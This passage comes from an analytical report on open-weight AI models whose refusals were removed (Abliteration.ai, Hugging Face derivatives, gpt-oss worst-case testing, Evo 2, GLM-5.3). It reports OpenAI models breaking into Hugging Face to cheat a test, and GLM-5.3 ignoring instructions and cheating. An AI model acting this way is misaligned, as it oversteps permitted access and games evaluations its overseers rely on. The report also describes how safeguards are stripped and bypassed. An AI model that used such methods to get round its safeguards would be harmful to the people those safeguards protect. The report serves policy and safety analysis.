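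In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a different GLM-5.3 derivative, which its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. In November the maker still had another GLM-5.3 derivative on the site. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the maker claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model advertised for attacks and left others up.

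The two derivatives started from the same model and came from the same maker, so the first may have been removed because of the wording on its page. If so, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander name. The maker's conditions may also have helped the second one stay up. They give the maker a chance to see who wants the files, but they also let the person who removed the safeguards decide who gets access.

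Hugging Face can easily find most of these models because their makers label them for users to find. It could use any of its usual measures against them and the compressed copies. In 2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 1,916 of the 11,598 models it examined (16.5%) carried the "Not For All Audiences" tag. The study treats the tag as a sign that Hugging Face had found a policy breach, but the tag is only a warning label.

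Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the altered models to everyone goes further. This distinction matters less as programs like Heretic get easier to use, because making an altered model may soon be as easy as downloading one.

Altered models also reach people who never visit Hugging Face. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that include such a model, recommend one or use one by default. Someone who installed one of these applications for another purpose may not know that its model's safeguards have been removed. The application's maker can switch to another model in the next version.

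### Abliteration.ai sells access

Abliteration.ai, a company in Palo Alto, California, has turned the technique into a paid service. In August 2026 it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, which it said would do the offensive cybersecurity work that other models refuse. Customers send requests to the company's servers instead of downloading the weights, so they don't need the expensive hardware that a model of this size requires.

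This gives Abliteration.ai the same control over its service as the developer of a closed model, and it already uses some of that control. In Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a spokesperson said the company's models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company therefore accepts that a seller should refuse some requests, but disagrees with larger developers about which ones.

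Its limits left out some obvious dangers. TechCrunch found that the service would write code to steal Chrome passwords and would help grow a dangerous pathogen, according to Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* adds that the company was working on preventing violence and offered customers a way to set their own limits. Customer-set limits would help a business that wants to restrain the users of a product it builds on the service, but a customer who intends to commit a crime will leave them off.

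Abliteration's *Developer-Controlled Security AI* limits its security service to authorised testing and research, and requires customers to have written permission from the owners of any system they target. The company says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts. But it had not introduced robust identity checks when SC Media described the service, and it advertised its next model with "zero input/output retention". If it keeps neither requests nor answers, it will struggle to work out later what a suspicious customer did. It could still screen requests as they arrive or act on outside complaints, though the victim of an attack would rarely know which model the attacker had used.

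The company began selling that next model, an altered version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, on 23 October 2026 as a cheaper option for "defenders". Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two major vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. A website's owner could use a model without refusals to check whether an attack would still work after a repair, but an attacker could also use it to find websites that had not yet been repaired. A low price helps both, and the company had no robust way to tell defenders from attackers.

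Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Members of Congress had known about altered models for months. NCITE (2026) had demonstrated them on Capitol Hill on 22 April, and Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available they were "on kind of the black market". The models were openly available on Hugging Face, and by August a company in California was selling access to them.

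### The case for models that do not refuse

Some people who warn about these models also see uses for them. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that they can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Hunter suggested that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack they were trying to prevent. Both work for organisations that draw attention to the danger, so their view is more persuasive than a seller's would be.

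Security testing is the most practical of these uses. Companies hire testers, often called red teams, to attack their systems before criminals do. A tester may need to write a working exploit, and a model that refuses to write any exploit hinders that work. Abliteration.ai's co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. Some security firms agree that altered models help with advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Firms that can do their own fine-tuning have less need for publicly available models without refusals.

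Ordinary users also have reasons to want fewer refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Someone who runs an altered model at home avoids such refusals and keeps the conversation private. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues helped establish the technique for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about the results.

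A red team or police force could apply to a supplier for a model stripped of its refusals and show why it needs one. Only private users need such models to be available to anyone anonymously.

### Hugging Face and the attack logs

People in this debate often cite the trouble Hugging Face had with closed models after the July 2026 break-in. Staff had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code to reconstruct what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the closed models' safeguards hindered this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

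David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, concluded that safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), Delangue told Forlini that attackers ignore safeguards and that defenders "need the same capabilities". He argued that open models were the fastest way to give those capabilities to everyone, including small companies.

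The incident is good evidence for having open-weight models. GLM-5.2 did the work that the closed models refused to do, and nobody at Hugging Face had to ask a supplier's permission. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the company did not have to send the logs, or the stolen credentials in them, to another company. A closed model would have lacked this advantage even if it had not refused. But Hugging Face had equipment and staff that many victims of an attack would not have, so the case gives weaker support to Delangue's point about small companies.

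Hugging Face's experience is poor evidence in favor of refusal-stripped models. It used Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, not a derivative altered to answer everything. The ordinary version read the logs without refusing, so the staff didn't need an altered one. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which is more cautious than Sacks's conclusion or Delangue's remarks.

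The attack on Hugging Face came from a closed developer's own testing, so it does not show that defenders were facing criminals with altered open models. Hugging Face did not know at first which model the attacker had used. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had broken in to get information that would help them cheat in a test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) observed that models are especially capable of such operations when someone has removed the safeguards meant to restrict them.

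Vetted access to closed models would have solved part of the problem. A provider could confirm in advance that a customer defends computer systems, then relax the safeguards for that customer. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, said no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. She recommended that security teams keep a vetted model on their own machines as a backup, without giving up the safeguards on hosted models.

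A backup is sensible because a company under attack can't wait to be vetted. Vetted access also wouldn't have kept the evidence private. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's programme that weekend, it would have sent OpenAI the attack logs, which contained the credentials OpenAI's models had stolen from Hugging Face.

Reading the record of an attack is also much easier to permit than writing a new attack, and Hugging Face's experience helps little in deciding who should have a model that writes attacks. Red teams may well need a model that produces working exploits, but they normally have a contract with the owner of the system they are testing. Abliteration.ai's terms already require written permission, and the company could ask to see it before opening an account.

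## gpt-oss and Evo 2: testing before release, and a finding after it

Google did not tell the Financial Times whether its safety testing covered models with their refusals removed. OpenAI had run such a test on gpt-oss in 2025 to find out what an attacker could turn the model into, while it could still decide not to publish it.

Earlier that year the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, had taken a different precaution with Evo 2, a model of DNA. The institute left certain viruses out of the training data so that the model would learn little about them. After the release, researchers found that fine-tuning could restore some of the model's missing ability with those viruses.

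### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, under the same irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence as WizardLM-2. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI instead fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and kept these versions private.

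The team imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. Few criminal groups have these resources. If such an attacker could not make the model dangerous, a weaker attacker using similar methods probably could not either.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want, and rewarded answers that complied. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

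They then tried to make the model more skilled. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including practice at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task where it lagged furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

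### The result against the "High" threshold

Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High.

The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it scored a single point higher. Its scores had risen substantially on several tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it still did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

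The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures had general causes, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

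The margin in biology may have been narrow. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included testing by hand, rated the altered model below o3 in reliability and depth. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as past the High threshold in biology.

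OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, which the altered gpt-oss beat by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Two more Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during this work. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

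OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models for the same purpose or give them the same tools, so the real gap between them and gpt-oss was probably smaller than the scores suggest. This supports OpenAI's conclusion. But the conclusion was also easier to reach because other companies had just released stronger models. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, open models could pass a dangerous level through a series of small steps, none of which looks important alone. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

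### The outside reviewers

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI followed 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones.

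OpenAI changed the test in response to some of this advice. It added training material on correcting laboratory procedures and wrote a new test from procedures that were not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. It rejected a recommendation to drop an older test that covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, because it thought dropping the test would leave a major gap. OpenAI published the urgent recommendations it had rejected, with its reasons, so readers can judge them.

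The reviewers had no power to stop the release. They commented on the method, and SecureBio supplied its own results, but OpenAI's internal group decided what the results meant. OpenAI had spent a great deal on the model and wanted to release it. Its conclusion may still be right, but it would have been easier to trust if an independent body had had a say in it.

### What the test could not cover

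Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had improved results by having several AI agents divide a task. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

The team also did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology in several training datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. This is some evidence that the filter achieved little and that an attacker would gain little by restoring the material.

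Other developers have had better results with filtering. Casper and colleagues conclude that its effects tend to last when it removes material from a whole scientific or engineering field, but that it works less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing requests. They add that developers rarely disclose how much they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one filter succeeded and another failed.

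### Evo 2 and the viruses left out

Evo 2 learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Scientists use it to predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and to propose new stretches of DNA. The Arc Institute developed it with Nvidia and several universities, and released it in February 2025.

Arc excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. According to Arc Institute's March 2026 progress report, *Evo 2*, Arc's own tests confirmed that the exclusion made the model worse at tasks involving human viruses. When testers tried to make the model generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

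This safeguard should be harder to remove than a refusal, because Evo 2 would first have to be trained on data about human viruses, whereas a language model stripped of its refusals already contains the information it withheld. But much of the data missing from Evo 2 is public. Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on data about viruses that infect people and reported the results in November 2025 in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*.

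The fine-tuned model recovered some of its missing ability to make predictions about such viruses, including one that was not in its training data. On that virus, it did somewhat better than chance, the original model did no better than chance, and an existing specialised tool did much better than both. On another measure, the fine-tuned model's advantage over a comparison version on unfamiliar viruses was not statistically significant.

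Black and colleagues showed that a user can partly reverse the safeguard. They tested only predictions, so their study does not show that the altered model could design a working virus. It also does not show that Evo 2 would give an attacker anything that the specialised tool does not. The researchers had limited computing power and may have underestimated how much a better-equipped team could recover. They withheld their code and some details of their method to avoid helping anyone misuse the model.

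A second group reached a similar view. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that biological models could quickly relearn excluded knowledge in some cases, and may have had some of it all along. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* lists Scale, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio among the organisations behind that work.

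Another result is more encouraging for developers who filter their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that restoring the lost ability took more resources in larger models. The study examined protein models, so this may not hold for Evo 2.

Hosts could hardly treat fine-tuning itself as a sign of misuse, since Arc's own researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 to design viruses that attack only bacteria, hoping to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Sixteen of the 285 designs they tested worked. Black and colleagues also warn that a model with little knowledge of human viruses may be less useful for developing vaccines.

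### Who heard about the Evo 2 finding

At least some of Evo 2's developers knew about the study. Black and colleagues thank Garyk Brixi, the Evo 2 paper's first author, for help with the fine-tuning, and Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote both papers. But the study mentions no formal report to Arc or reply from it. Informal contact probably got the researchers better help than a complaint form would have, but it left no public record of whether Arc considered the result or who decided what to do about it.

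Arc Institute published its progress report several months after the study. The report repeats that leaving out the viruses weakened the model, but doesn't mention that fine-tuning can partly undo this. It lists more than 88,000 downloads from GitHub and more than 100,000 from Hugging Face, and describes no new warning or restriction on either site.

Arc had good reason to leave the model up. The recovered ability was weak, a better tool for the task already existed, and other scientists were using Evo 2 to study Alzheimer's disease and livestock genetics. Leaving the study out of the progress report is harder to justify, because a reader would think the safeguard was stronger than the evidence suggests. Arc could easily have added a sentence about the study there and on each download page.

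### A test before release is a forecast

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the modifications its own staff could make at the time. But the relevant question for the release was what anyone could do with the model in later years. To apply its results to those years, OpenAI had to assume that future attackers would not have much better methods or tools. It allowed for cheaper computing by imagining a rich and skilled attacker, but it could not test a fine-tuning method that nobody had invented yet.

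Better tools can also make an unchanged model more dangerous. The altered gpt-oss often failed at hacking tasks because it lost track of time or gave up. A later program that plans the work and prompts the model to try again might fix some of those faults without changing its weights.

The skill an attacker needs can also fall. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that leaving data out of training slows or deters misuse but does not block it. Fine-tuning a biological model used to require experience in computational biology, and AI coding assistants now do part of that work. A developer that had counted on attackers lacking that experience would have to revise its forecast even if its own model had not changed.

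A forecast can also overestimate the risk. Tse and colleagues point out that society may become better at withstanding a particular harm, for example if companies that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive. A capability that is too dangerous to publish one year may then be acceptable to publish later.

Arc's forecast had a simpler weakness, because the tests in its progress report covered Evo 2 trained without the viruses, and anyone who downloads the model can train it on them. Arc could have asked for the later experiment before publishing the weights, since two of the experimenters were already on the Evo 2 team. Black and colleagues want developers to go further and use tests that can rule out a harm with reasonable confidence. Most current testing looks for evidence that a model is dangerous, and finding none may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

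### What the November 2026 framework proposes

Tse and colleagues would require a test like OpenAI's before any release of frontier weights. They ask developers to consider the many versions of a model that other people might make, and to give auditors full access to the weights. Models that surpass the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below it would get a simpler evaluation.

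This saves effort on models that add little risk, but if the best closed models become extremely capable, a model well behind them could still be dangerous. The framework also sets fixed danger levels, which it calls red lines, and crossing one would suspend a model's release. A developer would need to check a model against the red lines before choosing an evaluation, or it might choose the simpler one for a model that needed the thorough one.

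For models with intermediate risks, Tse and colleagues recommend a staged release. A developer might let selected security researchers test the model, then sell access through its own servers, and publish the weights last, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Until the weights are published, the developer can still correct a fault for everyone or cancel the release. The early stages also show how people use the model, which may differ from what the developer expected.

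Customers who rent access can't alter the weights freely, so that stage would probably not have revealed the weakness in Evo 2's safeguard. Only testers with the weights could have found it, but giving weights to more testers makes a leak like LLaMA's more likely. A developer could reduce this danger by having auditors work on its own machines.

The framework is less useful after release. It has developers retest a model after a material change to its training, design, tool use or method of release. That covers a new version better than an old one that has become more dangerous because of someone else's invention. If a published model later crosses a red line, the framework calls for "ecosystem-level responses".

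### What a developer could promise in advance

When it publishes the weights, a developer could fill part of this gap by naming a private contact for reports and promising to reply within a set time. Black's team already knew people who had built Evo 2, but many researchers who find a fault won't know anyone at the developer. A formal channel would also create a record of when the developer received a finding and what it decided.

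It could also commit to repeating its worst-case test, perhaps six months, one year and two years after release, with the best tools and fine-tuning methods then available. Fixed dates matter because by then the developer will have newer models to promote and little to gain from bad news about an old one. Few developers could afford to repeat OpenAI's whole exercise, but they could rerun the most important tests with newer software. They could stop once attackers had better open models and no reason to use the old one.

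Finally, the developer could promise to post the results on the download page, even when nothing has changed. A notice should name the affected versions and explain what users can do, but not how to reproduce the danger. The notice might still attract the wrong people, as the withdrawal of WizardLM-2 did. For a serious finding, the developer could warn hosts and the government first and publish soon afterwards.

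These promises would make inaction easier to see. If OpenAI had promised to retest gpt-oss by August 2026 and then published nothing, anyone could have asked why.

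## GLM-5.3: official warnings about weights already downloaded

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced the language model GLM-5.3, but it held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model too good at hacking to release them immediately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. By then, people had been able to download the weights for weeks.

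### From announcement to warning

The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* dates the launch to August, after the two-week delay, so Z.ai probably published the weights on about 28 August, and no later than the 31st. The intervals in the table start from 28 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
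| 14 August | Z.ai announces the model and holds back the weights | 14 days before |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 0 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | 20 days |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its report | 32 days |
| Early October | Hugging Face removes one derivative marketed for cyberattacks | About 5 weeks |
| 30 October | The press reports tests by the security firm Irregular | 63 days |
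| 11 November | Similar derivatives are still on Hugging Face | 75 days |

Altered copies appeared much sooner than the warnings. In August, Abliteration.ai launched its paid service with a version of GLM-5.3 that had its refusals removed. If the company worked from the public weights, this took only a few days. By the time of Anthropic's report, other people were sharing altered versions online, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. Z.ai had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it.

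### What the two-week hold was for

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. The company reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai planned to use the two weeks to test and strengthen its controls while selected security partners used the model under supervision. According to KrASIA, Z.ai would at first limit the most sensitive functions to these partners and to users whose identity it had verified.

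Z.ai itself decided how long to hold back the weights. Axios doesn't name the partners or the tests they were to run, and doesn't identify anyone who could have extended the delay or refused to approve the release. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the partners found a serious problem or what result would have made Z.ai keep the weights private. OpenAI had disclosed more about gpt-oss, naming the outside reviewers and publishing the recommendations it rejected.

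The hold could still give Z.ai time to train the model to refuse more requests, although anyone with the weights could undo that training. It could also let Z.ai's partners look for flaws in their own software before attackers had the same model. But two weeks is short for this, because security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the arrangement "temporary guardrails", in contrast to the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to their most capable hacking models.

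Z.ai also offered defenders help that would outlast the hold. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, the company released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Z.ai also opened a site for disclosing flaws and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

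The two weeks were the last chance for an objection to change who got the weights. At least one competitor spoke up in that time, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning on 17 August about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Z.ai had by then published its own test scores, but CAISI and Anthropic would not publish their results for another month or more.

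### CAISI's assessment

CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, and about four months behind the leading US systems. In earlier work on other Chinese models, CAISI made such estimates by combining results from many tests into one score, then plotting the scores against release dates to see how long ago US models reached a given level. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time.

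An estimate in months is easy to grasp, but it depends on the choice of tests. It also leaves out the safeguards that ordinary customers face. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers switched off the safeguards around the closed US models to measure their full ability. A criminal who rents access to one of those models would normally face the safeguards, so an open-weight model that is four months behind in ability may still be more useful to that criminal than the closed one.

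CAISI took 20 days with GLM-5.3, which was fairly quick for CAISI. Z.ai released the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), published a summary on 17 July, 31 days after the model's release.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July, before its weights were due. Moonshot had begun offering the model through its servers on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes found Kimi K3 well below the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

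Because the institutes worked quickly, their assessment was less thorough. They could run only some of their tests on the hosted model, and Kimi K3's overall score was less certain than other models' scores because it rested on a single benchmark. But even a rough result can affect the decision to publish if it arrives before release, while a precise result three weeks later is too late. GLM-5.3 was harder to test early because Z.ai gave access mainly to partners it chose during the hold.

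### Fifty exploits against 56

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders since April. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner does not want.

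One of the tests was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%).

The gap is too small to show that Mythos Preview is better. If both models had a true success rate of 12.9%, the average of the two results, there would be about a 53% chance of a gap at least this large over 410 attempts each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from GLM-5.3 being 3 points better to Mythos Preview being 6 points better.

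This does not prove that the models are equal, because a 6-point advantage would give Mythos Preview about 50% more exploits than GLM-5.3. The calculation also assumes that every attempt was independent. With 410 attempts at 41 vulnerabilities, each model probably tried each one ten times, and attempts at the same vulnerability tend to succeed or fail together. For predicting how the models would do on other vulnerabilities, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 41 than to 410, and the uncertainty is greater than calculated.

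Z.ai also reported an ExploitBench score. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the score is an average of how far the model got on each vulnerability, with credit for partial progress such as crashing the browser. Anthropic's count of complete exploits is more informative for somebody worried about attacks, because a model can earn partial credit without completing any exploit. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 32% on the benchmark, yet it never reached the last stage, in which an attacker can run any code they like on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

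### Anthropic's other tests

Anthropic also used an internal test in which a model must take over a running program and control which instructions it carries out next. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. With so few successes, the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little. Even the improvement over GLM-5.2 could be luck, since two equally good models with four successes between them would split them four to zero about one time in eight. The ExploitBench result is better evidence that GLM-5.3 had become a strong hacking model.

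Both tests might overstate a model's skill if it has seen the answers in training. ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws from 2024 onwards, and both models' training text may include discussions of them. Anthropic's sessions with human researchers partly reduce this doubt, because in one session GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in the software that controls wireless and graphics hardware.

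Security experts guided these sessions, so the results show how much the model can help an expert. A beginner might get stuck much earlier. Anthropic also ran the tests in isolated environments, where nobody was trying to detect or stop the attack.

In a test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. This took eight hours, including 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Criminals can already study a published security fix to find out what it repaired, then attack people who have not installed it. If a model can do most of that work overnight for $20, companies that install browser updates once a month are taking a much larger risk than before.

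### How often the safeguards failed

Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives success rates of 64% and 92% for two techniques that work on the original model. The 100% figure apparently comes from a version whose refusals Anthropic had removed. Stokel-Walker reports that this version complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

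Tom's Hardware reports refusal rates of 6% for the altered GLM-5.3 and 14% for the altered GLM-5.3-Flash, while DonanımHaber reports a fall from over 90% to 3%. These rates do not contradict the 100% compliance rate, because a model can comply with every request in one set of tests and still refuse a few in another. The 3% and 6% are harder to reconcile. Both articles put the computing cost of the alteration at $4,400, but Tom's Hardware gives that cost for the Flash model, which it reports at 14%. One of the articles may have confused two models or two sets of requests. The practical difference is small, because even a model that refuses 14% of harmful requests answers about six in seven.

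The original GLM-5.3 refused direct requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware. Z.ai's safety training therefore had some effect on people who asked once and gave up. In July, NIST found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that anyone who ran it on their own machines could get around its safeguards.

None of the same attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison favours Anthropic, which chose the attacks and reported the results. Claude's safeguards can also be bypassed, as happened with Fable 5 in June.

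### Anthropic's interest and CAISI's

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and loses business when customers move to a cheaper open-weight model. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It suggests that the report could reflect growing hostility to open weights among closed developers, but calls this speculation. Admitting that a free model nearly matched Mythos Preview supports the case for restricting open-weight releases, though it does little to sell Claude.

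CAISI has no product to sell, but it belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival, so its findings are not free of national interest. The two reports agree on how far GLM-5.3 was behind. Mythos Preview appeared in April and the GLM-5.3 weights four to five months later, in late August, which fits CAISI's estimate of about four months. Z.ai had also made strong claims for the model in August. Both Z.ai, which benefits if its model seems capable, and Anthropic, a competitor arguing for restrictions, have a reason to overstate what GLM-5.3 can do. CAISI's result is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between the two companies would be alone.

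### The cost of running it privately

Tom's Hardware doubts that many criminals could use an altered GLM-5.3, because the model needs about eight powerful graphics processors, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. The article estimates that renting them would cost about $30 an hour, and that producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422.

That estimate is probably too high for an organised group. It assumes the machines produce a single stream of 100 tokens a second, but operators normally process many requests at once and get far more output from the same hardware. Attackers also don't each have to pay for the alteration, because one person can remove the refusals and upload the altered model for everyone else.

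Rented access is much cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a test run of up to 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices. This figure isn't directly comparable with the $8,422, because GLM-5.2 is an older model and many of the tokens may be text that the model reads, which is cheaper than text it writes. But it suggests that most people, including most criminals, will prefer to use somebody else's machines.

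An attacker therefore has to choose between cheap access through a company that could watch for abuse and expensive private access that nobody can watch. This made the warnings useful to inference providers. A provider that read Anthropic's report could conclude that GLM-5.3's own refusals were not enough and add a filter or check who its heaviest users were. But not every provider will act on the warnings. Abliteration.ai launched its second altered model after both reports had appeared.

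### Irregular's tests in October

In October, Irregular reported on how Z.ai's original version of GLM-5.3 carried out whole attacks. Irregular tested the model on 13 scenarios, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of the tasks, and it completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how the model entered a simulated network through one application, reached internal services and coordinated work on several machines.

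GLM-5.3 still performed well below the best closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, although The Straits Times notes that the two sets of scenarios were not identical. The "at least once" standard is also generous, because an attacker on a real network may be caught after the first failure.

Irregular then tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws its researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it memorized, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects much of the evidence about AI hacking. Memorization does not explain the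 three completed attacks, which came from a separate test.

GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers told it not to. This finding mainly concerns honest users, such as a company that gives the model access to its systems and expects it to stay within limits. Irregular advised such organisations to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. They have good reason to follow that advice, but an attacker who reads about GLM-5.3's hacking ability might take the report as a reason to use the model.

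### Who acted on the warnings

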